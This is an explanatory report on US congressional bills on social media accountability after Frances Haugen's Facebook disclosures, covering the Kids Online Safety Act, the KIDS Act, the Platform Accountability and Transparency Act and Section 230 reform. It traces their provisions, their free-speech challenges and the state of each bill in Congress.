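# US congressional bills on platform accountability after the Haugen disclosures

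## What did Haugen ask Congress to do, and which bills followed?

Since 2021, members of the US Congress have introduced bills to hold social media companies accountable for their services' effects on users. Many followed the disclosures of Frances Haugen, a product manager who joined Facebook in 2019 and left in 2021 with copies of internal documents. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them in September 2021. (The company Facebook renamed itself Meta that October.) Some of the bills would require companies to protect minors, some would open platform data to outside researchers, and others would let injured people sue over what an algorithm recommended.

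*Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), her written evidence to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, describes a career spent largely on ranking and recommendation systems at Google, Pinterest, Yelp and Facebook. At Facebook she worked on civic misinformation and then on counter-espionage. She did not work on child safety, as she told senators several times, so her evidence about teenagers rests on the documents rather than on what she saw herself.

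### The documents and Facebook's reply

Most of the findings on teenagers came from surveys and interviews by Facebook's own staff. The best known is that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three of the teenage girls who had recently had such problems, as O'Sullivan, Duffy and Jorgensen reported in *Instagram promoted pages glorifying eating disorders to teen accounts*. Senator Ted Cruz left out that condition when he put the number to Haugen, and she did not correct him. Other documents covered compulsive use. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on September 30, 2021, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted company researchers' conclusion that teenagers "have an addict's narrative about their use" (*Protecting Kids Online*, 2023).

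The documents also dealt with engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, comment, share or keep watching. Haugen explained the problem at the October 5 hearing, published as a separate volume that is also titled *Protecting Kids Online* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). Posts that provoke a strong reaction get more clicks and comments, so the formula moves them up the feed. People who see their posts do well this way then write more like them. Facebook had built its feed around such a measure, "meaningful social interactions," in 2018. By Haugen's account, staff proposed in April 2020 to remove a component they had linked to hate speech and misinformation, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, declined to do so, even in countries at risk of violence, if the overall measure would fall. She did not know why, but her best guess was that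 employees' bonuses depended on the measure.

Facebook disputed the Journal's interpretation of its research on teenagers more than the documents themselves. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, called the Journal's account a mischaracterization, and on September 29 the company released two of the slide decks with its own notes. The next day Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, told senators about a survey of teenagers who reported any of twelve problems, such as loneliness or anxiety. For every problem except body image, girls who had it were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Among girls who had felt sad in the past month, 57 percent said Instagram made things better and 9 percent said it made them worse.

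Davis added that the research did not measure cause and effect. Facebook attached the same warning to its slides, saying that the answers were subjective perceptions and that the method could not support causal claims. The warning is fair for the one-in-three figure, and it applies equally to the 57 percent figure, which Davis offered as evidence that Instagram helps.

Facebook also criticized Haugen herself. A spokeswoman said Haugen had spent less than two years at the company and had never attended a meeting with its top executives (McGregor, 2021). Zuckerberg wrote that the charge of putting profit over safety was "just not true." Neither reply addressed Facebook's secrecy about its research, which it had not given to academics or lawmakers who asked for it, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). In August 2021, Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked Zuckerberg in writing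 whether company research had ever found harm to young people's mental health. The reply, as Blumenthal read it out, did not answer the question and said only that Facebook knew of no expert consensus on how much screen time is too much.

### The test account

Blumenthal's office also ran an experiment in which staff registered an Instagram account as a 13-year-old girl and followed a few easily found accounts about extreme dieting and eating disorders. Blumenthal told the September 30 hearing that within a day, Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders. O'Sullivan and colleagues reported that the account names included "I have to be thin" and "Eternally starved." They sent Instagram five accounts from the list, and the company agreed that all five broke its rules and removed them. The reporters then repeated the experiment and got similar recommendations.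 Blumenthal's staff repeated it in December and got similar recommendations within an hour, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

The imaginary girl had already followed accounts of this kind, some of which Instagram's rules prohibited. The test therefore shows that the system quickly recommended more of what she followed, but not that it could create the interest. Haugen described an internal Facebook test that began with a milder interest, healthy recipes, and still led researchers to content promoting anorexia. Because the girl was imaginary, the test using her account also does not show how such recommendations affect a real child.

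### Haugen's requests

A parent who sued over those recommendations would face Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230), a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content posted by others. Its central sentence bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or what a company writes itself. In the test account's case, other users made the posts and Instagram's software selected them for a 13-year-old. Lawyers disagree on whether that selection is the company's own conduct or part of publishing other people's content. By 2021, federal appeals courts had mostly treated it as publishing.

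Haugen wanted companies to be liable for how their algorithms select content. When Senator Jerry Moran asked what Facebook would fear most, she recommended changing Section 230 so that it no longer covered decisions about algorithms. She reasoned that companies have limited control over what users post but "one hundred percent control over their algorithms." She told Senator John Thune that she thought Facebook would drop engagement-based ranking altogether under such a rule. She offered no evidence for this prediction beyond her knowledge of the industry.

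In her written evidence, however, she warned that changes to Section 230 "will not be sufficient" and called access to data for independent research the starting point for regulation. *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), her submission to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee for December 1, does not mention Section 230, although the hearing was about reforming it. She asked instead for outside audits and oversight, arguing that nobody could check the company's claims. Her exchange with Moran is compatible with this written evidence, since she treated liability as useful but secondary, but the exchange alone gives the wrong impression of her priorities.

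Her answers to senators, some of them in writing after the October hearing, spelled out what disclosure might mean:

- Facebook would publish 10 percent of the public posts that more than 1,000 people had seen, with data about each post. She wanted this above all for content that reached minors.
- It could keep internal research private for a year or 18 months, and would then have to release it.
- It would list its automated systems for detecting harmful content, the languages each one covers and how well it works in each language.
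- It would publish the code behind any figures it released, because the assumptions in a data analysis can hide the result.

She also wanted a dedicated federal oversight body. She said the only people then trained to interpret a platform's internal experiments had learned to do it inside the companies. A regulator would give them a place to do "a tour of duty" after leaving and could work with academics on data requests that protect users' privacy.

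Her other main proposal was to add friction, or small obstacles that slow the spread of posts. One was to make users open a link before sharing it. Another was to disable the share button after two reshares, so that anyone further down the chain would have to copy and paste. Haugen wrote that this limit cut misinformation about as much as Facebook's entire fact-checking program. She first raised friction in reply to Senator Brian Schatz, as something she would do if she ran the company, and did not set out a law that would require it.

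Haugen advised against some popular ideas. She argued that breaking up Facebook would leave the same ranking methods in each piece, and she feared that advertising money would go to Instagram, leaving Facebook without funds for safety. She doubted that letting users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed would help, because people might pick the more addictive one. She also distrusted remedies that depend on identifying bad content because, by her account, Facebook's systems caught 3 to 5 percent of hate speech and worked worst in languages other than English.

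### The bills

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which may hold hearings and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House and the Senate must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so most bills need support from both parties. A Congress lasts two years. If a bill has not passed by the end of that term, its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number.

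The table lists the main bills before the 2021–22 Congress, which heard Haugen testify, with their numbers in that Congress. "Older" marks bills first introduced before her October testimony. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, would enforce most of the bills in the table.

| Bill | Number | Lead sponsors | First introduced | Lever | Status in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
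| Filter Bubble Transparency Act | S. 2024 | Thune, Blumenthal, Blackburn | October 2019 | Option of a feed that does not rely on personal data | Older |
| Kids Internet Design and Safety Act | S. 2918 | Markey, Blumenthal | March 2020 | Ban on some design features for minors | Older |
| PACT Act | S. 797 | Schatz, Thune | June 2020 | Disclosure of moderation practices; Section 230 exception for content a court finds illegal | Older |
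| Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act | H.R. 2154 | Malinowski, Eshoo | October 2020 | Section 230 exception for amplification in civil rights and terrorism cases | Older |
| SAFE TECH Act | S. 299, H.R. 3421 | Warner, Hirono, Klobuchar | February 2021 | Section 230 exceptions for paid content and certain claims | Older |
| Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act (JAMA) | H.R. 5596 | Pallone, Doyle, Schakowsky, Eshoo | October 2021 | Section 230 exception for harmful personalized recommendations | New |
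| Social Media NUDGE Act | S. 3608 | Klobuchar, Lummis | February 2022 | Research and FTC rules on friction | New |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | S. 3663 | Blumenthal, Blackburn | February 2022 | Duty of care toward minors | New |
| Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act | H.R. 6796 | Trahan, Schiff, Casten | February 2022 | New FTC bureau; researcher access | New |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) | S. 5339 | Coons, Portman, Klobuchar | December 2022 (draft December 2021) | Researcher access to platform data | New |

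JAMA is the bill most closely linked to Haugen. House Democrats published it ten days after her Senate testimony. One sponsor, Representative Mike Doyle, said "We finally have proof that some social media platforms pursue profit" at public expense, which Hendrix (2021), in *House Democrats To Propose Bill To Reform Section 230*, took as a reference to her evidence. Representative Frank Pallone accused the platforms of "knowingly choosing profits over people," nearly Haugen's own phrase.

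KOSA is less closely tied to Haugen's testimony, because the plan to legislate came before it. Blumenthal and Blackburn were already questioning Facebook in August, and on September 30 Blumenthal called that day's hearing the third in a series "intended to help us draft legislation." Haugen had approached Blumenthal's office by then. Senators did credit her with adding momentum, and Senator Amy Klobuchar told her, "I think you are the catalyst for that action."

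Haugen can only have given sponsors of the older bills an occasion to try again, and her answers on two of those bills were lukewarm. When Thune asked whether Congress should pass legislation like the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, she replied that the issue was not just giving people an option, and recommended oversight or a change to Section 230. Senator Edward Markey's bill would ban visible like counts for young users, but Haugen told him that, according to Facebook's own research, hiding likes did little about social comparison as long as comments stayed. She was more willing to endorse Markey's proposals on children's privacy, including a ban on targeted advertising to children.

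The House hearing of December 1 also covered both old and new bills. The Benton Institute's *Holding Big Tech Accountable* lists four on the agenda, and only JAMA was new since October. The parties wanted different things from Section 230 reform. Pretoria News (2021) reported that Democrats sought to make platforms do more to protect vulnerable groups, while Republicans complained that platforms were suppressing conservative views. Haugen urged the members not to get caught in "a long, drawn out debate over the minutiae" of competing bills.

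## What would the Kids Online Safety Act require, and why is it not law?

KOSA would require online services to take reasonable care that the features they use to hold young people's attention do not contribute to harms listed in the bill, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House has never voted on a version with that duty of care.

Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the current bill, S. 1748, in May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced its text with a substitute from Blackburn and approved it on August 5, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the substitute's duty, coverage and knowledge standard in nearly the same words as the original text. The original, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), sets out the remaining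 requirements in detail.

### What the Senate bill requires

The bill covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. It defines a minor as anyone under 17 and a child as anyone under 13. The 2025 text exempts email, ordinary text messaging, nonprofits, schools, libraries, and news and sports sites whose videos relate to their own reporting. Many of the rules apply only when a platform knows that a user is a minor. That includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," and the FTC would have to publish guidance on what the phrase means.

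Under the duty of care, a platform must "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature." A design feature is anything that encourages minors to use the service more. The 2025 text gives autoplay, notifications, badges and appearance-altering filters as examples, and it also includes recommendation systems that draw on personal data. The platform must use that care to prevent and mitigate these harms:

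- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
- depressive and anxiety disorders that a clinician could diagnose and that relate to compulsive use
- compulsive use itself, meaning persistent use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping or learning
- physical violence or online harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity
- sexual exploitation and abuse
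- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol or gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty applies only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could foresee the harm and that the design feature contributed to it. The 2025 text adds that platforms do not have to stop minors from deliberately searching for content or from finding information about preventing these harms. It also bars the government from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints.

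The bill would also require platforms to let minors limit who can contact them, hide their personal data, restrict features such as infinite scroll, and replace personalized recommendations with a chronological feed. These settings would default to the most protective level the platform offers. Parents could see a minor's settings and limit time and purchases, but they could change privacy settings only for children under 13. Platforms would have to answer reports of harm within 10 days, or 21 days if they have fewer than 10 million monthly users.

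Services with more than 10 million monthly US users that mainly host user-generated content would need an independent audit every year. The resulting public report would cover how many minors use the service, how long they spend on it, how its design prolongs use, and whether its safeguards work, including in languages other than English. Haugen had asked for similar detail by language, but about systems that detect harmful content. The bill would also ban market and product research on children under 13 and require parental consent for such research on older minors. Depending on how courts read "product-focused research," this could restrict surveys like the ones she disclosed.

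The FTC could seek civil penalties for any violation. Under the 2025 text, state attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and audits, but not over the duty of care. The bill gives parents no right to sue. Most of these rules would take effect 18 months after enactment. A separate title of the bill incorporates the Filter Bubble Transparency Act.

### The bill and the test account

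Much of this text would apply to the Instagram account that Blumenthal's staff opened for an imaginary 13-year-old. Instagram is a covered platform, and the company would know she was a minor because the registration gave her age. Eating disorders are among the listed harms, and a personalized recommendation system suggested accounts that promoted them. Facebook's own research would make it hard for the company to argue that it could not foresee the harm.

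The case is harder because she already followed diet accounts, and Instagram could argue that following an account is a request for similar ones. The FTC could answer that she never asked for the accounts Instagram recommended. The FTC would also have to show what a careful company would have done differently, because a duty of reasonable care does not guarantee a good result.

The bill's default settings might protect a minor more reliably than its duty of care. If the most protective setting means no personalized recommendations, a minor's account would start without them, and a state attorney general could enforce that rule without proving that the recommendations harmed anyone.

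The 2025 text also leaves Section 230 unchanged, so Instagram could still invoke that protection against the FTC.

### How the duty changed

The first version, S. 3663 of February 2022, was much broader. It told platforms to act in the best interests of minors and to prevent harm from material on the service as well as from its design. State attorneys general could enforce all of it. LGBTQ groups feared that a hostile attorney general would call posts about gender identity a danger to mental health, and that companies would delete such posts to avoid a lawsuit. (That version also had a section on researchers' access to data, which the sponsors later dropped.)

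In February 2024 the sponsors narrowed the duty to design features and left its enforcement to the FTC alone. GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and other major LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition. The revision removed the risk that state attorneys general would each interpret the duty differently, but it left enforcement open to political influence because the president appoints the FTC's members. Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) remained opposed.

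The version the Senate passed on July 30, 2024 combined KOSA with the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA 2.0. COPPA 2.0 would extend the federal privacy rules for children under 13 to teenagers and ban advertising targeted at either group. Only Senators Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden voted against the combined bill.

In September the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version, H.R. 7891, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891* (2024), prepared for the committee's markup, still had a section headed "Duty of care." House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill's aim but worried about free speech, and he never scheduled a floor vote. In December the sponsors negotiated further changes with X, Elon Musk's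 social network, to address that concern, but Johnson did not change his mind and the bill expired.

### The House alternative

The Republican sponsors of the later House version dropped the duty of care. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (2025), offered by Representative Gus Bilirakis in December, replaces it with a section called "Preventing harm to minors." In March 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee put a version of KOSA into the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) and approved the package 28 to 24.

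In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a revision. It merged 14 proposals, including COPPA 2.0, according to the law firm Crowell's client note *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29. The table compares the House bill's KOSA section with the Senate bill, drawing on the Congressional Research Service and, where marked, the 2025 Senate text.

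| | Senate bill (S. 1748) | House KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in creating and using design features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures, suited to the platform's size |
| Harms | The House's four groups, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and compulsive use | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling; financial harm from deception |
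| Services | Social media, games, messaging apps and video streaming | Services mainly for sharing user-generated content that also use personal data for advertising or recommendations |
| Knowledge of age | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances | Knew or should have known |
| Yearly audits | Large platforms only (2025 text) | All covered platforms |
| Who enforces the main obligation | FTC (2025 text) | FTC and state attorneys general |
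| State laws | Preempts those that conflict (2025 text) | Preempts those that conflict; states may protect minors further |

A week before the vote, Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). After it passed, he and Blackburn called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). The test account supports their main complaint. Because the House list leaves out eating disorders, the recommendations Blumenthal's staff recorded would fall outside the platform's main obligation. The girl could still opt out of personalized recommendations, but Instagram would have no duty to make them safer.

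The House bill is stricter in other respects. It requires audits of smaller platforms, and it lets state attorneys general enforce the main obligation.

By June 2026, the House and Senate disagreed less about preemption of state law than about the duty of care. The December 2025 House draft would have displaced any state law related to its provisions, but the bill the House passed sets minimum requirements that states can exceed. A state could give parents more control than federal law requires, but probably could not prohibit game companies from limiting users' spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The bill also preserves state product liability law, which many lawsuits against social media companies rely on.

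### Free speech and the courts

Opponents argue that the duty in the Senate bill is too vague for a company to know when it has done enough. Psychologists disagree about what causes anxiety or depression in a given teenager, so a company facing penalties may hide any post on the subject. Paul told the Senate in September 2026 that the duty would "inevitably lead" to "the stifling of First Amendment protected speech" (quoted in Ibrahim, 2026, *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*). David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the bill would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors (reported in Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

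The sponsors reply that the duty concerns design and leaves users free to post and search for what they like. That is convincing for autoplay or late-night notifications, which a company can restrict without looking at what a video is about, but less convincing for recommendations. To reduce the risk of eating disorders, Instagram would have to identify posts about dieting and recommend fewer of them, and its software might also limit posts about recovery. The viewpoint clause does not fully solve this problem, because courts also distrust laws that single out a topic, whatever the viewpoint.

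Courts have already considered some of these arguments in cases about state laws. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) lists laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia that courts rejected partly because of how the laws defined a social media platform. A federal court also blocked a Utah law on addictive design features because of its definition. In such cases, judges treated the whole law as a restriction on particular content or speakers because it exempted certain kinds of site. The Arkansas court objected that exempting professionally made content favored film studios and news organizations over "the TikTok chef, and the citizen journalist." NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought many of these cases and opposes KOSA on similar grounds.

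Both federal bills share this weakness. KOSA exempts news and sports sites, and the House bill covers only services built around user-generated content. Bilirakis told a December 2025 hearing that the House was learning from the state cases, because "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child." Dropping the duty of care removes one provision that could be challenged in court, but it does not fix the definition of covered services.

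The state rulings are weaker evidence against the duty itself. Many of the state laws required platforms to check ages before minors could open accounts, which neither version of KOSA expressly requires. The Congressional Research Service also notes that courts have found some limits on design do not restrict speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting personalized feeds for minors, but blocked its rule on displaying like counts. A court could plausibly uphold KOSA's duty as it applies to notifications and reject it for some recommendations.

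Age checks are a separate dispute. Both bills include a disclaimer that they do not require platforms to verify age. Mullin (2026), in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, an EFF article that Techdirt republished, argues that the House bill's other provisions make this disclaimer "look hollow." If a company is liable for users it should have known were minors, its safest choice may be to check everyone's age, which would require adults to identify themselves too.

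The Senate's wording creates a similar incentive, though FTC guidance might reduce it. A company could also give every user the protections meant for minors, but it would lose advertising and engagement. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in 2025, but that law applies to websites with sexual material harmful to minors. Other courts have applied a stricter test to age checks on general social media.

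### The AI trade and the end of the session

In June 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness, if Congress blocked state artificial intelligence laws. The White House wanted companies to face one national set of rules. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported the negotiations and the objections of free speech groups.

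Blackburn had linked KOSA to the debate over state AI laws before. In June 2025, while the Senate was debating a moratorium on those laws, she filed KOSA as a replacement for an amendment she had submitted with Senator Ted Cruz (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Her 2026 draft AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, again combined KOSA with limits on state AI laws.

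The trade could win KOSA votes from members who care more about AI, but it has drawbacks for the bill's supporters. Depending on the wording, it might displace state rules that protect children from AI chatbots. It would also add an age verification mandate to a bill whose sponsors have long denied that it requires one. The KIDS Act, which the House passed 19 days after Stan's report, has no general ban on state AI laws.

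The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 1748 by voice vote that August. Cruz, the committee's chairman, put the number of cosponsors at 75 in its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. On September 30 the sponsors tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Paul objected. The Senate then left Washington until after the midterm elections.

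Paul's objection blocked only the faster route to passing KOSA in the Senate. The Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), a transcript named after the unrelated bill that carried KOSA, shows him making the same argument in nearly the same words in July 2024. The Senate passed KOSA five days later. With 75 cosponsors, the bill has more than the 60 votes it needs to end debate. But Senate leaders would have to give it several days of floor time, and the House would have to accept the duty of care it had removed.

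The annual defense bill offers another route to passage, because Congress nearly always passes one and members attach other measures to it. In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reported on November 17 that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill included a child-safety measure by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin. That measure, which is separate from KOSA, would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp did not report that the package included KOSA.

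KOSA had not become law by early December 2026. The congressional term ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill's sponsors have already had to reintroduce it twice, in 2023 and 2025.

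## What data would researchers get, and why has that bill stalled?

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) would make the largest social media companies give approved researchers some of the data they hold and publish more about what their users see. Senators have introduced it three times since 2022, and no version has reached a markup.

Facebook and its critics disagreed about what the surveys of teenage girls in Haugen's documents showed. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because only Facebook had records of what those girls had seen. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, said "We cannot let Big Tech grade its own homework" in the press release *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026).

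Data that a company shares voluntarily may also be wrong. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given academics through a partnership called Social Science One left out about half of its US users. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who had co-founded the partnership, published a draft law the next month. His Platform Transparency and Accountability Act would have a federal agency decide which university researchers got access and would require platforms to provide it. Coons and Senators Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar based their December 2021 draft, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, on that idea.

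### What the bill would require

Coons and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the current version, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025, according to the official record (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). Two bill-tracking sites describe a research program much like the one in the previous bill (PolicyRisk, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*; PolicySoup, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*). The previous bill's text describes the program in more detail (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2023).

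PATA covers services that have at least 50 million monthly users in the United States and exist mainly for people to interact with other users' posts and see ads. Researchers must work for a US university or nonprofit, so academics at foreign universities and journalists at commercial newsrooms could not apply.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, would judge each proposal's scientific merit and decide, in consultation with the FTC, which data the project needs. The bill excludes private messages, biometric data and precise locations. Under the 2023 text, the request must also be feasible and proportionate, and the data must not be available elsewhere. The FTC would then set privacy and security conditions, such as encryption, removal of identifying details or a log of researchers' keystrokes.

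A separate safe harbor would protect journalists and academics who collect public information from a platform themselves, and they would not need NSF approval. The 2023 text lists three methods: automated collection, test accounts, and data that users donate, for example through a browser extension.

The FTC would also have to write rules requiring platforms to publish:

- **Ads:** a searchable library showing who paid for each ad, whom it targeted and how many people it reached, kept for a year after the ad last ran
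- **Popular posts:** posts that at least 10,000 people have seen and posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, with data on how far the platform's algorithms promoted them
- **Ranking:** a report at least every six months on how recommendation systems work
- **Moderation:** statistics on posts that broke the platform's rules

Some of these disclosures match what Haugen requested. Under the 2023 text, the ranking report must cover the measures a company uses to set employees' pay, which would test her guess that bonuses discouraged Facebook from changing its feed. The threshold for popular posts is ten times higher than the one she suggested, though the 2023 text adds representative samples of public posts. The bill does not require companies to publish internal studies like the ones she copied.

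A platform that withheld data from an approved project would face FTC penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. The researchers could also ask a court to order access. Researchers who broke the privacy conditions, even through negligence, could face civil or criminal enforcement.

### A study of what teenage girls see

Under the safe harbor, a university team could study how often Instagram recommends eating disorder accounts to girls like the imaginary 13-year-old in Blumenthal's test. The team could register dozens of fake accounts for girls like her, vary what each one follows and record the recommendations automatically. Without legal protection, it would risk a lawsuit because Instagram's terms prohibit fake accounts and unauthorized automated collection. The study would improve on Blumenthal's test, but the accounts would still not belong to real children.

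To study real teenagers, the team would need Instagram's own records. It might request the recommendations shown to girls aged 13 to 15, along with the accounts each girl already followed. The procedure in the 2023 text would then run as follows:

1. A university ethics board approves the study or finds it exempt.
2. The NSF approves the project and specifies the data.
3. The FTC sets the safeguards, perhaps requiring the team to work inside a secure system that Meta provides.
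4. Meta can comment and appeal, for instance by arguing that the safeguards are too weak.
5. If the appeal fails, Meta provides the data and cannot cut off access unless it reasonably believes the team has broken the safeguards.
6. The FTC checks the team's paper for personal information and trade secrets before publication.

The team could then compare girls who already followed diet accounts with girls who did not. That would show whether Instagram introduces girls to this content or mostly gives them more of what they chose, which Blumenthal's test could not establish. The comparison would not show whether the content made anyone ill, because Instagram does not hold medical records and the ban on identifying users would stop the team from matching its data to a health survey. To study that, the team would need volunteers willing to share both their feeds and their health information.

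The procedure also gives the government a great deal of control. The 2023 text sets no deadline for decisions on proposals, and neither version lets a court review a refusal. The NSF may not reject a researcher for political affiliation, but the 2023 text has no similar rule against rejecting a proposal for its topic. That gap has mattered more since April 2025, when the NSF announced that it would stop funding work to combat misinformation if the work could be used to restrict protected speech.

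### Four versions and no markup

| Version | Sponsors | Who could apply | Section 230 penalty | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 draft | Coons, Portman, Klobuchar | University researchers | Loss of protection for withholding data | None (draft only) |
| December 2022, S. 5339 | Coons, Portman, Klobuchar, Cassidy | University and nonprofit researchers | Loss of protection only if withholding data contributed to the harm | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
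| June 2023, S. 1876 | Coons, Cassidy, Klobuchar, Cornyn, Blumenthal, Romney | University and nonprofit researchers | None | Commerce |
| December 2025, S. 3292 | Coons, Cassidy; McCormick joined in January 2026 | University and nonprofit researchers | None | Commerce |

The draft's main penalty for platforms that withheld data was the loss of Section 230 protection, as TechYes' *New social media transparency bill would force Facebook to open up* (2021) reported. Only university researchers would have had access to the data, according to a comparison by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022).

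The first bill the senators introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), kept the threat of lawsuits but made it almost impossible to use. A person suing a platform would have needed a final ruling that the company had withheld data from an approved project, and proof that this failure was "a direct and substantial contributor" to their injury. A girl harmed by Instagram's recommendations could rarely show that the company's failure to give a university data had caused her injury. The clause also cited the wrong section of the bill, apparently because the sponsors had renumbered the draft without updating the reference.

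The sponsors dropped the clause in 2023, and ModernAction's *Understanding S3292* describes the current bill as leaving Section 230 unchanged. Dropping the clause weakened PATA little, since FTC penalties and court orders are more direct ways to make a company hand over data. The change also kept the bill out of the parties' dispute over Section 230.

Removing that obstacle did not get the bill a vote. The 2022 version had no realistic chance, because the sponsors introduced it 13 days before the congressional term ended. The 2023 version had six sponsors, three from each party, but it spent 18 months in the Commerce Committee and expired without a markup. By August 2026, KOSA had 75 cosponsors and the 2023 bill's successor had two. Neither was Klobuchar or Blumenthal, who had both sponsored the 2023 bill.

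The committee has spent its time on other children's bills. Its August 2026 markup covered KOSA, the SCREEN Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act (McKinney, 2026, *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*). PATA is probably easier to postpone because it gives parents no new controls and prohibits no harmful practice.

Coons has also tried to pass the safe harbor separately. In 2025 he drafted an amendment to S. 1829, a bill on child sexual exploitation. Its text expressly protects accounts "designed to observe information that is recommended" to minors, so it would cover a repeat of Blumenthal's test.

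### Other attempts to open platform data

Representative Lori Trahan's Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act (H.R. 6796) of February 2022 came closer to the federal oversight body Haugen wanted. Her *Section-by-Section* describes a new Bureau of Digital Services Oversight and Safety, with company duties that vary by the size and type of service. Researcher access was one part of that system. The bill expired in January 2023 without a markup.

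The first version of KOSA would have had the Commerce Department run a program through which researchers could obtain platform data on harms to minors. Later versions replaced that program with studies that the FTC would commission from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and gave other researchers no right to the data.

### Privacy and compelled disclosure

The trade association NetChoice argues that PATA would force companies to make personal data less secure. NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, predicted "dozens of Cambridge Analytica-style data breaches" in *Senate Could Make User Data Less Secure with New Proposal*. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic who had collected it through a personality quiz app.

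PATA addresses much of what went wrong in that case. The academic passed the data to a company, and PATA would ban commercial use and any disclosure to third parties. Szabo's other point, that hackers can break into even a careful researcher's files, is harder to answer. A secure system run by the platform would reduce the risk, but the 2023 text only requires the FTC to consider mandating one. Users would receive notice that platforms share data but would have no right to opt out.

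NetChoice also objected that the bill shields researchers from liability for a breach. That is mostly wrong for approved projects, where negligent researchers can face enforcement. The objection was fair for the safe harbor in the 2022 and 2023 bills, which blocked all civil claims, including those by users, against people who had taken reasonable precautions. PolicyRisk describes the 2025 safe harbor as protection from lawsuits by platforms, which would leave users free to sue.

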